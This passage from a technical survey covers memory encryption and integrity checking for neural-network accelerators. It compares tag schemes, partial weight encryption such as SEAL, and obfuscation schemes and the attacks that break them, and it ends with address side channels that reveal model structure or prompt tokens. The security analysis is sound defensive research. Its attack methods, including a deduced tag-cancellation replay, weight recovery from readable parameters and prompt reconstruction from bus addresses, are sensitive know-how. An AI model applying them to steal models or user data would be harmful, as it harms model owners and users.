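A cache for recently used tags helps less in an accelerator than it would in a processor. In *Securator*, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2023) simulated TNPU with an 8-kilobyte tag cache and found that about 35% of lookups missed, because a neural network streams through its data and rarely reuses it soon. GuardNN has no tag cache. It sizes each block to match the accelerator's transfers, which are 512 bytes in the prototype.

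Larger blocks can save much less than the table suggests. *SeDA* reports a simulation of MgX on a server chip in which 64-byte blocks increased traffic by 12.5%, as the arithmetic predicts. Switching to 512-byte blocks should have removed most of that increase, but it cut traffic by only 3.6%. *SeDA* attributes this to large blocks not lining up with tiles. The chip has to fetch a whole block to verify it, even if it needs only a small part.

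### When two layers cut the same tensor differently

The obvious solution is to give each tile its own tag. This suits weights, because usually only one layer reads them and the designer knows how they will be divided into tiles. Activations are harder, because the layer that writes them and the layer that reads them may use different tile shapes.

*S2Loop* (Strzeszynski, Tong and colleagues) gives an example in which one layer writes a 12-by-12 array of numbers in 4-by-4 tiles and the next layer reads it in 6-by-6 tiles. Each 6-by-6 tile overlaps four of the 4-by-4 tiles. If each 4-by-4 tile has one tag, the chip must fetch all 64 numbers in those four tiles to use 36. Over the whole array, it reads 112 extra numbers just to check tags.

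Convolutions, the sliding filters in image networks, cause a similar problem within a single layer. When a filter covers three rows at once, neighboring input tiles share two rows. The chip either stores the shared rows twice, with two sets of tags, or reads blocks that extend beyond the tile. Ordinary matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model, doesn't have this overlap.

The chip could also read the tensor back between layers, verify it and write new tags that fit the next layer's tiles, but this requires a full extra pass through memory. In *SecureLoop*, Lee, Yan and colleagues (2023) built a tool that tries to avoid this pass by choosing block sizes and tile shapes together. It first finds the fastest schedules for each layer separately, treating the encryption engine as a limit on memory speed. Then, for each tensor, it arranges a tile's numbers in a line, row by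 row or column by column, cuts the line into equal blocks, and tries every block length.

Simulating every choice would take too long, so the tool uses remainders to count wasted reads. Suppose a layer writes a 30 × 30 tile of numbers, and the next layer needs only columns 10 to 29, counting from zero. If the blocks run along the rows and have length u, block number k starts at column u × k mod 30. With u = 7, every block that starts in columns 4 to 9 crosses into the needed region, so reading it also fetches unneeded numbers. A similar condition covers blocks that wrap around to the next row. Euclid's algorithm can quickly count the values of k that meet these conditions.

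In this example, blocks of 10 numbers along the rows waste nothing, but the next layer has to read 60 tags. Blocks of 300 numbers down the columns also waste nothing, because each fills exactly ten columns, and the next layer reads only two tags.

The tool's last step chooses schedules for all the layers together, since a schedule that is slightly slower for one layer may suit its neighbor's blocks. Trying every combination would be impractical, so the tool uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. In each round, usually for 1,000 rounds, it picks a layer at random, swaps in another of that layer's six best schedules, and keeps or rejects the change. Lee and colleagues report that SecureLoop's schedules reduced the extra traffic from encryption and checking by 37% to 94%, compared with one tag per tile. Some operations still require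 new tags, such as adding the outputs of two layers in a separate step. Most language models contain two such additions per layer, so they would benefit less unless the chip does the additions before writing the result to memory.

SecureLoop's blocks are segments of a line, and sometimes no segment fits both layers. For the 12-by-12 array, its best choice is 2-by-4 blocks, which waste 48 reads and need 24 tags. Strzeszynski and colleagues cut along both dimensions instead. Since 2 divides both 4 and 6, 2-by-2 blocks fit both tile shapes, so the chip wastes no reads but has to read 36 tags.

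Xuan and colleagues turned this idea into a general rule in 2026. For each dimension, take the two tile lengths a and b and the length o of their overlap, and compute the greatest common divisor (gcd):

block length = gcd(a − o, b − o, o)

For tiles of length 4 and 6 that start at the same place, the overlap is 4 and the rule gives gcd(0, 2, 4) = 2. The rule also handles sliding filters, where two neighboring tiles of ten rows each that share two rows give gcd(8, 8, 2) = 2.

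The rule removes wasted reads but doesn't account for the size of the tags. *S2Loop* counts each tag as a single number, which makes its 2-by-2 blocks look twice as good as SecureLoop's. With one-byte numbers and 8-byte tags, they would be worse, adding 288 bytes where SecureLoop's add 240. The advantage returns at realistic sizes. If every tile were ten times longer in each direction, the blocks would be 20 by 20 and still add 288 bytes, while SecureLoop's would add nearly 5,000. But tiles of length 15 and 16 have no common divisor except 1, so every number along that dimension would fall into a separate block, and a compiler would have to avoid such pairs.

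Xuan and colleagues can use small blocks because their design combines the tags of a whole layer into one, so it doesn't have to fetch a tag for each block.

### One tag for a whole layer

Shrivastava and Sarangi introduced layer-wide tags for accelerators in Securator, which they first described in the preprint *Seculator*. The chip still computes a tag for every 64-byte block, but it XORs the tags into a few 32-byte registers on the die instead of storing them in memory.

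One register, W, collects the tags of all blocks that a layer writes. A second, R, collects the tags of partial results that the same layer reads back. A third, F, collects the tags of the finished results when the next layer reads them for the first time. Suppose a layer writes a block three times as it adds up partial sums, with tags t₁, t₂ and t₃. It reads back the first two versions to continue adding, and the next layer reads the third. Then W = t₁ ⊕ t₂ ⊕ t₃, R = t₁ ⊕ t₂ and F = t₃. If nobody has tampered with the data, the following holds for the layer as a whole:

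W = F ⊕ R

XOR gives the same result in any order, so the next layer can read the blocks in whatever order its tiling requires, but it must read every block at least once. The scheme therefore doesn't work for networks that skip data depending on the input, which Shrivastava and Sarangi exclude.

Because the XOR of the tags doesn't depend on their order, the check may miss blocks that have been moved. *SeDA* describes a re-permutation attack, in which the attacker shuffles the blocks of a layer. If each tag depends only on the block's ciphertext, shuffling leaves the tags and their XOR unchanged, so the check passes and the chip accepts wrong data. Xuan and colleagues illustrate the attack by swapping two tiles, which they say would still decrypt correctly. But in their own design the pad depends on the address, so the swapped tiles would decrypt to noise, which the chip would also accept.

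The attack doesn't work on Securator. Its tag is a SHA-256 hash of a secret stored in the chip, the layer number, the feature map (one channel of the layer's output), the version number, the block's index within the feature map, and the data. If an attacker swaps blocks 2 and 6, the chip hashes block 6's data with index 2 and gets a tag that it never computed when writing. Shrivastava and Sarangi say explicitly that including the block's position prevents swapping, and the 2022 preprint has the same formula. The defense in *SeDA* uses nearly the same inputs and adds the physical address. The attack is therefore a good reason to include position in the tag, but it doesn't show a flaw in Securator. (*SeDA* also gives Securator's block size as 32 bytes, which is actually the size of its tags.)

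Securator does seem to have a different weakness, which involves data that a layer reads more than once. Layers often reread inputs, for example to compute another group of outputs. Shrivastava and Sarangi XOR the tags from every read of this data into a separate register. If the data is unaltered, the tags cancel to zero after an even number of reads and leave the same value as the first read after an odd number. They conclude that the inputs are safe because the equation above verifies the first read.

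But altered data can cancel as well. Suppose a layer reads a block three times. The attacker leaves it alone for the first read, flips a bit before the second and keeps it flipped for the third. If the correct tag is t and the altered block's tag is t′, the register holds:

t ⊕ t′ ⊕ t′ = t

This is the expected value, but the chip has used the altered block twice. The attacker doesn't need to know t′, because the chip computes it. Including the block's position doesn't help, since all three reads have the same position and version. The attacker has to time the change, but the reading schedule is regular and the addresses are visible. Shrivastava and Sarangi don't discuss this attack. It is deduced from their published equations and has not been shown on hardware. Separately comparing each complete pass over the tensor with the first pass would prevent it.

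No earlier layer has written the weights, so the chip also needs a trusted reference tag for them from when the owner loaded the model. Without one, weights altered before the run and read twice would also cancel to zero. *SeDA* counts repeated checks of overlapping tiles as redundant, which is correct only if the data stays on the die between uses, because the chip has to recheck any data it fetches again from memory.

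XORed tags suit a language model's key-value cache. When the chip appends a token's keys and values, it can XOR their tag into a running total without reading the earlier entries. Generating the next token normally requires reading the layer's whole cache anyway, so the check needs no extra reads. With a 32-byte total for each layer, an 80-layer model needs about 2.6 kilobytes per conversation. Models that read only selected parts of the cache would need a total for each part.

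### Using data before the check finishes

When each tag covers a small block, the chip can verify the tag before using the data. SecureLoop assumes this order, so no unverified data reaches the arithmetic units. A 1.75-gigabyte layer doesn't fit on the die, so the chip has to multiply most of the layer's weights before it can finish computing a tag for the whole layer.

Securator verifies a layer's output while the next layer reads it, so it detects an error only after the next layer has computed with the bad data. *SeDA* and its 2026 extension offer tags for single blocks, tags for layers, and one tag for all the model's weights. The model tag takes up the least space on the chip, but its check finishes only when inference ends.

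If the chip holds its output until the check is complete, the user never receives a wrong answer and only loses time. For an image classifier, the delay is the time it takes to process one image. A language model reads its weights again for every token, so the chip could complete a check after each one. If the chip checks only at the end of a reply that the server is already sending, the user may have read hundreds of corrupted words, or a software agent may have acted on them. Mixture-of-experts models can't use a single model tag this way, because the chip reads only some of the weights for each token. With 256 experts in each of 80 layers, one 32-byte tag per expert would take up about 655 kilobytes.

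After a failed check, the chip has to discard everything it has written to memory since the last successful one, as well as withhold its output. If it computes a key-value cache entry from altered weights, it still encrypts the entry and gives it a valid tag, which proves only that the chip wrote the data, not that the data is correct. In training, the discarded data includes the weights. Each update overwrites the old ones, so the owner has to go back to a copy saved before the tampering. Securator is designed to reboot the system after a failed check, although its prototype didn't include the alarm.

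Late checks can also expose secrets. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small part of the network called the router selects experts based on the activations. An attacker could flip the sign of one encrypted activation and watch the memory addresses to see which experts' weights the chip fetches. Whether the selection changes reveals something about the activation, and the attacker already has that information by the time a check at the end fails. Networks with a fixed schedule don't have this problem. For these networks, Hua and colleagues' GuardNN even lets users turn off integrity checking altogether, which keeps the data secret but gives the user no assurance that the answer is right.

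Any design needs to check data that determines addresses before using it. This data includes token IDs, which the chip uses to look up rows in the embedding table, and the page tables for the key-value cache. An altered entry could make the chip read or overwrite the wrong part of memory long before checking a layer or model tag would reveal the change. This data is tiny compared with the weights, so checking it in 64-byte blocks adds very little traffic.

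## Encrypting only some of the weights

An accelerator that encrypts every tensor needs enough AES engines to keep up with the memory. Some designers have tried to use fewer engines by encrypting only the most important weights and leaving the rest in plaintext. If the cipher is the bottleneck and half of the data skips it, the chip can move data up to twice as fast.

Partial encryption is safe only if the designer can tell which weights matter and an attacker cannot infer the hidden weights from the readable ones. Relearning the hidden weights must also take the attacker about as much effort as training a copy without any stolen weights, or else the readable weights make the model easier to copy.

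### How SEAL chooses what to encrypt

The best-documented design of this kind is SEAL, which Zuo, Hua and colleagues described in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020). They simulated an older NVIDIA graphics card, the GTX 480, with one AES engine in each of its six memory controllers. Together the engines could encrypt 48 gigabytes per second, but this type of memory moves more than 160 gigabytes per second. Encrypting everything cut the speed of matrix multiplication by about half.

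SEAL was designed for image networks, whose layers consist mostly of small filters. The filters of a layer form a table with one row for each input channel and one column for each output channel. SEAL adds up the absolute values of the weights in each row and encrypts the rows with the largest sums. This choice is based on research into pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller. Researchers had found that a network can lose its rows of small weights and regain its accuracy after some retraining, so Zuo and colleagues concluded that those rows reveal little of value.

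The pruning result supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that a network can work without its small weights if it keeps the large ones, but an attacker who has the small weights might still find the large ones easy to relearn.

An attacker who can read a layer's input X and output Y can solve Y = XW for the weights W, even if W is encrypted. For every encrypted row of weights, SEAL therefore also encrypts the input channel that the row multiplies. It fully encrypts the first two convolution layers, the last convolution layer and the final fully connected layers, because an attacker may know the network's input and output. Programmers reserve encrypted memory with a new command, `emalloc`, and data in ordinary memory bypasses the cipher.

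SEAL predates most of the designs that compute version numbers on the chip. The 2020 version stores an 8-byte counter field beside each 128-byte line of data, in an extra memory chip like those used for error correction. The controller fetches the two together, so it needs no separate access for the counter. The counter takes 56 of the field's 64 bits, and one of the remaining bits records whether the line is encrypted.

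Zuo and colleagues back up their choice of channels with a small algebraic example. Suppose a layer has two input channels, and SEAL hides the first input x₀ and its weight w₀₀:

x₀w₀₀ + x₁w₁₀ = y₀

From a single output, an attacker who can read everything else can calculate the product x₀w₀₀, but neither factor. If another readable output uses the same hidden input, the attacker also learns x₀w₀₂. If the two products are 6 and 10, the hidden weights have the ratio 3 to 5. In a real layer, the products of dozens of hidden channels add up and the network discards negative results, so the ratios are harder to extract. But the weights stay the same for every input, so an attacker can collect equations from as many inputs as the device will process. Zuo and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

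### What an attacker could rebuild

The shorter conference version, *SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators* (2021), tests whether an attacker could replace the encrypted weights by retraining them in three image classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34). The victim models were trained on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The attacker had 5,000 other images, generated 40,000 more by slightly altering them, and used the victim model to label them. The attacker then copied the unencrypted weights, set the rest to random numbers, and trained only those.

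The attacker's copy was about 94% accurate, the same as the victim, when all the weights were readable. When all of them were encrypted, the attacker had to train a network from scratch, which reached 75% accuracy. Encrypting the top 20% of the weights lowered the copy's accuracy to 80%, and once 40% or more were encrypted, the remaining readable weights gave the attacker almost no advantage.

The second test concerned adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker can craft them on a copy of a model to try to fool the original. Zuo and colleagues made 1,000 on each copy. About 20% of those made without any stolen weights fooled the original. The readable weights raised this rate sharply when SEAL encrypted less than 40% of the weights, but not when it encrypted at least half. Zuo and colleagues therefore chose to encrypt 50% of the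 weights.

At that setting, SEAL ran 1.34 to 1.4 times as fast as full encryption, which brought it to within about 20% of an unprotected chip. Full encryption increased the time per image by 39% to 60%. The 2020 version, which also stored counters beside the data, reported speedups of 1.4 to 1.6 times and a performance loss of only 5% to 7% compared with no encryption. The savings depend on AES engines being scarce. Hua and colleagues measured an overhead of about 3% for GuardNN, which encrypts everything.

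The security tests are weaker than they look for two reasons. First, the attacker had 45,000 labeled images, as many as the victim had trained on. Even a copy trained from scratch does fairly well with that much data, so knowing the readable weights can improve it only a little. Second, the attacker learned only from the victim's final answers. SEAL leaves about half of the channels between most layers readable, and anyone with access to the memory bus can record them. Recording them would provide thousands of intermediate values per image for fitting the hidden weights, instead of a single label. An attacker who used these values would probably need far fewer images.

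Those readable channels also affect privacy. Zuo and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the input, as the owner of a self-driving car might. On a server that processes other people's requests, however, SEAL would expose half of the activations computed from those requests.

### Disabling a network with a few changed weights

NPUFort, a 2019 design that Hua and colleagues cite, adds an AES encryption unit to an accelerator on a reprogrammable chip to encrypt the data its designers consider sensitive. *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption* (2019), by Cai, Chen and colleagues, proposes encrypting the smallest fraction of the weights, but for a different kind of hardware, chips that multiply inside the memory itself. This memory keeps its contents without power, so a thief could read the weights from a device that is switched off.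 Decrypting all the weights at every start would be slow and would wear out the memory cells, since a network such as VGG-16 has 138 million weights.

Cai and colleagues instead change a few weights per layer so that the network stops working. They calculate how strongly each weight affects the network's error, pick the 20 or 30 most influential ones in each layer, and add or subtract a fixed amount, 0.1 or 0.2, in whichever direction increases the error. The secret key is the list of positions and signs. The chip reverses the changes to each layer just before using it.

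On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, ResNet-101's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 0.14% after changes to at most 20 weights per layer, roughly 2,000 in total. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 0.7%. These results show that networks are easy to break, but they don't show whether the damage is hard to repair.

To see whether an attacker could find the changed weights, Cai and colleagues repeated their calculation on the damaged network. The 1,000 weights ranked as most influential in each layer included 9% to 14% of the changed ones in the three ResNets and 41% in VGG-16. Because there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 weights out of 1,000, they concluded that searching through the combinations would be hopeless. They also checked that the changed weights stayed within each layer's normal range and hardly affected its average and spread.

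However, an attacker doesn't have to identify all the changed weights. Nearly all the weights are still correct, so the obvious attack is to train the damaged network briefly on a few labeled images. Cai and colleagues did not try this. The changes may also be easier to spot than their checks suggest. In one layer of ResNet-18, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.034, so adding 0.2 to an average weight moves it almost six standard deviations from the mean. Some unchanged weights are that far out too, but an attacker could start with a short list of extreme values. If the network was fine-tuned from a published one, subtracting the published weights would shorten the list further.

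The damaged copy is useful to an attacker even without repairs. Adversarial examples made on it reduced the original ResNet-101's accuracy to 60%, compared with 24% for examples made on the original itself.

### Filling the gaps from a public model

SEAL's attacker replaced the encrypted weights with random numbers. Real attackers can often do better, because many companies fine-tune a published network on their own data. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested an attacker who also starts from a public model.

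Zhang and colleagues studied a related problem in software. An app on a user's device can run part of a network in an enclave on the processor, which the user can't read, and the rest on the GPU, where the user can read everything. Running a whole network in the enclave can be about 50 times slower, so developers shield only a part. One of the five approaches they tested, Magnitude, closely resembles SEAL. It keeps the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values in the enclave, along with some simple operations that contain no weights.

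The attacker copied the readable weights, took the missing ones from a public model, and trained the result on the victim's answers to a small number of queries, fewer than 1% of the victim's training images. For ResNet-18, the copies reached the following accuracy:

| Test images | Everything readable | Largest 1% hidden | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 89.9% | 19.9% |
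| CIFAR-100 | 81.6% | 74.8% | 15.4% |
| STL10 | 87.5% | 77.1% | 21.7% |
| UTKFace | 90.8% | 65.0% | 45.4% |

Averaged over three networks and four sets of images, copies of networks protected by Magnitude were 3.91 times as accurate as copies made with everything hidden. Copies of unprotected networks were 4.28 times as accurate. The attacker started from the public model even when everything was hidden, so the attack succeeded because it combined that model with the victim's readable weights.

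Because 1% is far less than the 50% that SEAL hides, Zhang and colleagues also increased the hidden share until the readable weights no longer helped the attacker. The enclave then had to do 90.6% of the network's computation on average, with a range of 61% to 100% depending on the network and the images. The share of computation isn't exactly the share of weights, but the result suggests that SEAL's 50% would often be too low against an attacker with a public model. The right share was also unpredictable, so a company would have to run the attack on its own network to find it.

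This setting is fairly similar to encrypted memory. The attack needs only readable weights, a public model and the victim's answers, and a bus probe on SEAL would expose the readable weights just as a GPU under the user's control does. But SEAL hides whole rows and fully encrypts several layers, and no one has run this attack on it. The attack is also much less effective when a company trains a model from scratch and never publishes a related one. For large language models of that kind, the tests on small image classifiers are weak evidence of how much the readable weights would help.

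### Structure shared by readable and hidden weights

Fine-tuning can also link the hidden weights to the readable ones mathematically. Companies often fine-tune large models with low-rank updates, in which every row of the change to a weight matrix is a mixture of the same few rows. The number of these shared rows is the rank. If the rank is 1, all rows of the change are multiples of each other. Suppose the attacker subtracts the public model and gets:

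| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 3 | hidden |

The hidden number must be 6, because the second column is always twice the first. If a design hides scattered weights, as Magnitude does, an attacker can recover them this way, apart from small rounding errors, without querying the model.

Hiding whole rows, as SEAL does, prevents an attacker from solving for the hidden weights exactly but still leaves them much easier to relearn. If fine-tuning makes a rank-16 change to a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, SEAL would hide 4,096 rows, or 33.6 million weights. But every row of the change is a mix of the same 16 rows, which the attacker can work out from the readable part of the matrix. The attacker then only has to learn how much of each goes into every hidden row, which is 65,536 unknown numbers, 512 times fewer. This follows from linear algebra and is not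 a published attack, and it applies only if the fine-tuning was low-rank and the base model is public.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of partial shielding to developers training the whole network on private data before deciding what to hide, by which time every weight contains some private information. With their design, TEESlice, developers choose what to hide before training. They leave a public network unchanged, attach small private layers to it and train only those layers. The private layers stay in the enclave, which does about 5% of the computation on average. Attackers' copies were only 1.23 times as accurate as copies made with everything hidden, and the protected networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones.

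An accelerator could similarly leave a public base model unencrypted and encrypt only the company's additions. It would still have to encrypt all the activations, since an attacker who sees the inputs and outputs of a private layer can solve for its weights. TEESlice masks activations with random numbers before sending them to the GPU. When a language model serves few users at a time, its weights make up most of the memory traffic, so leaving the public ones unencrypted would avoid most of the encryption work. This wouldn't help with a model trained from scratch, which has no public weights.

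### Disguising all the weights

A device can disguise all of the weights with little computation, instead of leaving some readable. The enclave reorders the columns of each weight matrix and multiplies each column by a secret number. The GPU computes with the disguised matrix, and the enclave undoes the changes in the result. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) showed that five widely used schemes are flawed because they all preserve the direction of each column.

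For example, if fine-tuning changes a public column from (3, 4) to (3.1, 3.9) and the disguise doubles it, the result, (6.2, 7.8), still points in almost exactly the same direction as (3, 4). Real columns have hundreds or thousands of entries, so unrelated ones are nearly perpendicular. An attacker can therefore match each disguised column to the public column closest in direction, then use some labeled data to work out the lengths.

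Wang and colleagues proposed a remedy called ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret vector v to each column:

disguised column = p × column + q × v

The numbers p and q differ from column to column, but v is the same for the whole matrix. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, used that repetition to break the scheme. A standard decomposition of the matrix finds the direction its columns share. Once the attacker removes that direction, enough of each column's original direction remains to match the column to one in the public model. In six tests on image, language and diffusion models, the attack paired 99.92% to 100% of the columns correctly, without querying the victim. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs.

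Wang and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for ArrowCloak's security, relating it to learning with errors, a problem that much of modern cryptography relies on. Liu and colleagues point out that the argument runs in the wrong direction. It shows that ArrowCloak's equations can be written in a form similar to learning with errors, but a proof would have to show that breaking ArrowCloak also solves learning with errors.

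Adding more secret vectors only partly defends against the attack. The rebuilt model agreed with the original on 95.5% of inputs with 64 vectors and on 48% with 512, but the attack still paired 99.98% of the columns. Each additional vector also increases the enclave's workload.

*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead covers every weight with a dense mask built from a few vectors. Xiong and colleagues reported that an attacker then did no better than with no stolen weights, and that inference took 1.49 times as long as without protection, compared with 112 times for running everything in the enclave. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, broke LoRO, ArrowCloak and a third scheme with one method. Devices regularly change how the weights are disguised, so the attack records several versions of the same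 weights and combines them to remove the masks. Their own scheme mixes rows and columns together and defeats this attack on average, but they tested it only against the existing attack, not one adapted to it, and they don't claim that it is secure in general. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SLIM*, write that no existing scheme is both fast and secure.

These attacks don't work on weights encrypted with AES. The obfuscation is weak because an untrusted GPU has to multiply with the obfuscated weights, which limits designers to simple operations that the enclave can undo with little computation. An accelerator that decrypts weights on its own die doesn't have this restriction, and AES ciphertext doesn't preserve the directions of the weight vectors for an attacker to compare with a public model. The attacks do apply to any accelerator that tries to reduce AES computation by only reordering,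 scaling or masking its weights in memory in the same way.

### Leaving weights open to alteration

Even if partial encryption kept the model secret, it would not stop an attacker from changing the weights. Without an authentication tag, an attacker can overwrite an unencrypted weight with any value, and the chip will use it. To set a weight encrypted in counter mode to an exact value, the attacker must know its old value.

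SEAL's ranking offers no protection against tampering, because it measures how much a weight matters at its present size. A row of weights around 0.01 may have almost no influence on the network, but it will dominate the layer if an attacker changes the weights to 1,000. The readable weights also help an attacker decide what to change.

Zuo and colleagues exclude tampering from their threat model and say that a designer can add an integrity tree to detect it. Without an integrity tree, tampering would also undermine SEAL's secrecy. The 2020 version keeps its counters in DRAM and increments a line's counter at each write. If an attacker restores an old counter before the chip reads the line, the chip's next write will reuse a pad. The bit that marks a line as encrypted is also in DRAM. If the memory controller relies on the stored bit when it writes a line back, an attacker could clear it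 and make the chip write secret activations unencrypted. Computing version numbers on the die, as MgX does, would prevent the first attack, and keeping a list of encrypted address ranges there would prevent the second.

Tags have to cover the unencrypted data too, which reduces the savings. AES-GCM can authenticate data without encrypting it. A 64-byte block needs one AES operation for its tag, compared with five for a block that is also encrypted. With half of the blocks encrypted, the average is three operations, so the chip saves 40% of its AES work instead of 50%. It also still has to store, fetch and check a tag for every block.

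## Hiding where tensors lie and in what order they are read

An accelerator can encrypt every tensor and verify every tag and still leak information through its memory addresses. A memory chip needs a readable address to select the right cells and a signal that distinguishes reads from writes, so each request carries both unencrypted. Encrypting the addresses would require giving the memory chip the key, but the research designs treat memory as untrusted. Anyone who can probe the bus can therefore record which addresses the accelerator uses, in what order and when.

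### Recovering a network's structure

In 2018, Hua, Zhang and Suh, who later worked on GuardNN, used such a record of memory accesses to reconstruct image classifiers whose data was fully encrypted. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026) describe the attack in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*. The attacker first finds the layer boundaries by looking for the first read of newly written data, and identifies the weights as data that the chip only reads. The attacker then counts the distinct addresses used for the input, output and weights between two boundaries to learn the size of each.

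The next step is to turn sizes into shapes. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, write the relations between them as equations. For a layer with a square input of width w₁ and d₁ channels, a square output of width w₂ and d₂ channels, and filters of width f:

input size = w₁² × d₁

output size = w₂² × d₂

weights = f² × d₁ × d₂

A further equation relates the two widths to the filter's step length and the zeros added around the image.

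In the third convolution layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, the attacker counts 43,264 inputs, 64,896 outputs and 884,736 weights. These counts fit the true shape, which has a 13-by-13 input with 256 channels, 3-by-3 filters and a 13-by-13 output with 384 channels. They also fit a 26-by-26 input with 64 channels and 6-by-6 filters that move two steps at a time. But each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the shapes have to agree throughout the network, which rules out most combinations. Running times rule out more, because they grow with the number of multiplications. This left 24 candidates, and the attacker can train all of them and keep the most accurate. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) treats these leftover candidates as a limitation of watching main memory and looks for clues in how the accelerator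 reuses data internally.

Mohammadi and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied such attacks on transformers, the type of network behind language models. The equations should be easier to solve for transformers, since most of the work is plain matrix multiplication. If a layer reads 8,192 numbers per token and 67.1 million weights, dividing the number of weights by the number of inputs shows that the layer outputs 8,192 numbers per token.

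### When traffic depends on the data

Some accelerators save memory traffic by not writing zeros, which can expose the weights as well as the network's structure. Many networks replace negative results with zero, so an output is max(0, wx + b), where x is the input, w a weight and b a constant called the bias. If w is 0.5 and b is −0.2, the output is zero until x exceeds 0.4. An attacker who can choose inputs raises x until an extra write appears on the bus at 0.4, and concludes that w/b is −1/0.4, or −2.5. A binary search locates the threshold to within a thousandth of the input range in ten runs. Hua, Zhang and Suh repeated this to get the ratio of each weight to its bias.

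Encryption doesn't help here because it hides the values but not how many of them the chip writes. *SparseLock* (2023) makes the same point about HuffDuff, a later attack in which the attacker feeds an accelerator images containing a single 1 among zeros and infers filter sizes from the volume of nonzero results. Writing the zeros like any other number would stop both attacks, but it would also give up the savings in traffic.

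The rate of memory accesses also leaks information. Che and Wang, in *DNNCloak*, measured about 95 accesses per millisecond in convolution layers and 32 in pooling layers, which shrink the image. According to *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021), such variations reveal a model's dimensions even if the chip encrypts its addresses, and an ordinary program sharing the chip can observe them. The proposed defense is to send traffic at a constant rate, which a compiler can plan because the network's memory demands are known in advance. To detect all 11 layer boundaries in the classifier VGG-16, an attacker would then have to accept about 9,000 false alarms for each real boundary.

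### What GuardNN promises

GuardNN, by Hua and colleagues, treats the network's structure as public and hides only the weights and the input. Two models with the same structure must therefore produce the same sequence of addresses on the bus, with the same timing, even if their weights and input images differ. GuardNN makes an exception for networks that prune themselves while running.

Language models need another exception for their first step, in which the accelerator fetches each token's row from an embedding table. If each row takes 16 kilobytes, an observer can subtract the table's starting address from the address on the bus, divide by the row size and get the token's number. The observer can thus read the user's prompt without breaking any encryption, and nearly all of the reply too, because the model feeds each generated token back in to produce the next one. Recommendation models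 have similar tables, in which the rows may stand for products a user has looked at.

Mixture-of-experts models reveal more in every layer. If a layer picks 8 of 256 experts, there are about 410 trillion possible selections. The model uses them very unevenly, but an attacker who can run the same model could still record the selections for known texts and compare them with a victim's. Fetching every expert for every token would hide the selection but multiply the expert traffic by 32. A server that processes many users' tokens together gets some of this protection without extra traffic, since their combined selections already cover most of the experts.

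### Fixed placement, reshuffling and oblivious access

Designers can hide addresses in three ways, which differ greatly in strength. The embedding table makes a good test for each.

The defense with the least overhead is to choose a secret placement once. The chip uses a key to compute a permutation, a rule that assigns each block of data a new address, so row 500 might lie where row 73,012 would normally be. An observer can no longer calculate the token's number from the address. But the same token always leads to the same address, so the trace is a substitution cipher, which an observer can break by counting how often each address appears. An attacker who can submit prompts under the same placement can instead build a complete dictionary of tokens and addresses by sending every token once.

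A fixed placement also does little to hide structure. The first read of a written address still marks a layer boundary, and the number of different addresses reveals the sizes. Che and Wang, and Liu and colleagues, acknowledge that random addresses alone don't stop the 2018 attack.

Periodically shuffling the blocks to new secret addresses makes the attacker's dictionary obsolete. The chip must re-encrypt each block it moves, because otherwise an observer could follow the unchanged ciphertext to its new address. Between shuffles, an observer can still see when a token repeats.

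With oblivious access, an observer cannot tell from the memory addresses which data the chip needed. For the embedding table, the chip could read every row each time and keep only the ones it needs. At 16 kilobytes per row, this adds 2.1 gigabytes of reads, only 1.5% of the 140 gigabytes of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model.

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) can hide the memory access pattern of any program by continually moving data and adding dummy accesses, so that all access sequences of the same length look alike. According to Liu and colleagues, it requires at least log N memory accesses for each real one, where N is the number of addresses. For a 140-gigabyte language model stored in 64-byte blocks, the base-2 logarithm of N is about 31, so the model would move more than 4 terabytes to generate one token. For the embedding table alone, the same formula gives 17 rows per lookup, or about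 280 kilobytes. ORAM is therefore practical for hiding the user's words, but not for hiding the model's structure.

### Shuffling only at the layer boundaries

Liu and colleagues at the University of Maryland wanted to hide the network's structure with much less overhead than ORAM. They shuffle only the memory in use around each layer boundary, because the 2018 attack begins by finding those boundaries.

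For each boundary between layers, the chip picks a period that starts at a random moment and contains the boundary, then shuffles all the addresses that the network will use during that period. The shuffle must not reveal the new order. In the simplest version, the chip reads all the blocks in address order, holds them on the die, re-encrypts them, and writes them back to the same addresses in the same order, with a secret permutation deciding which block goes where. An observer on the bus sees the same reads followed by the same writes, whatever the permutation. Liu and colleagues use the Melbourne shuffle, which needs less on-chip space, in proportion to the square root of the number of blocks. After the shuffle, an observer can't link a read to the write that produced the data, and so can't tell exactly when the next layer began.

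Two further measures leave the attacker's equations with more possible solutions. A random layout of the whole memory, fixed when the network is compiled, prevents the attacker from using neighboring addresses to tell inputs from weights. With dummy accesses, the chip reads and writes every shuffled address once, so the attacker learns only an upper limit on the number of real accesses.

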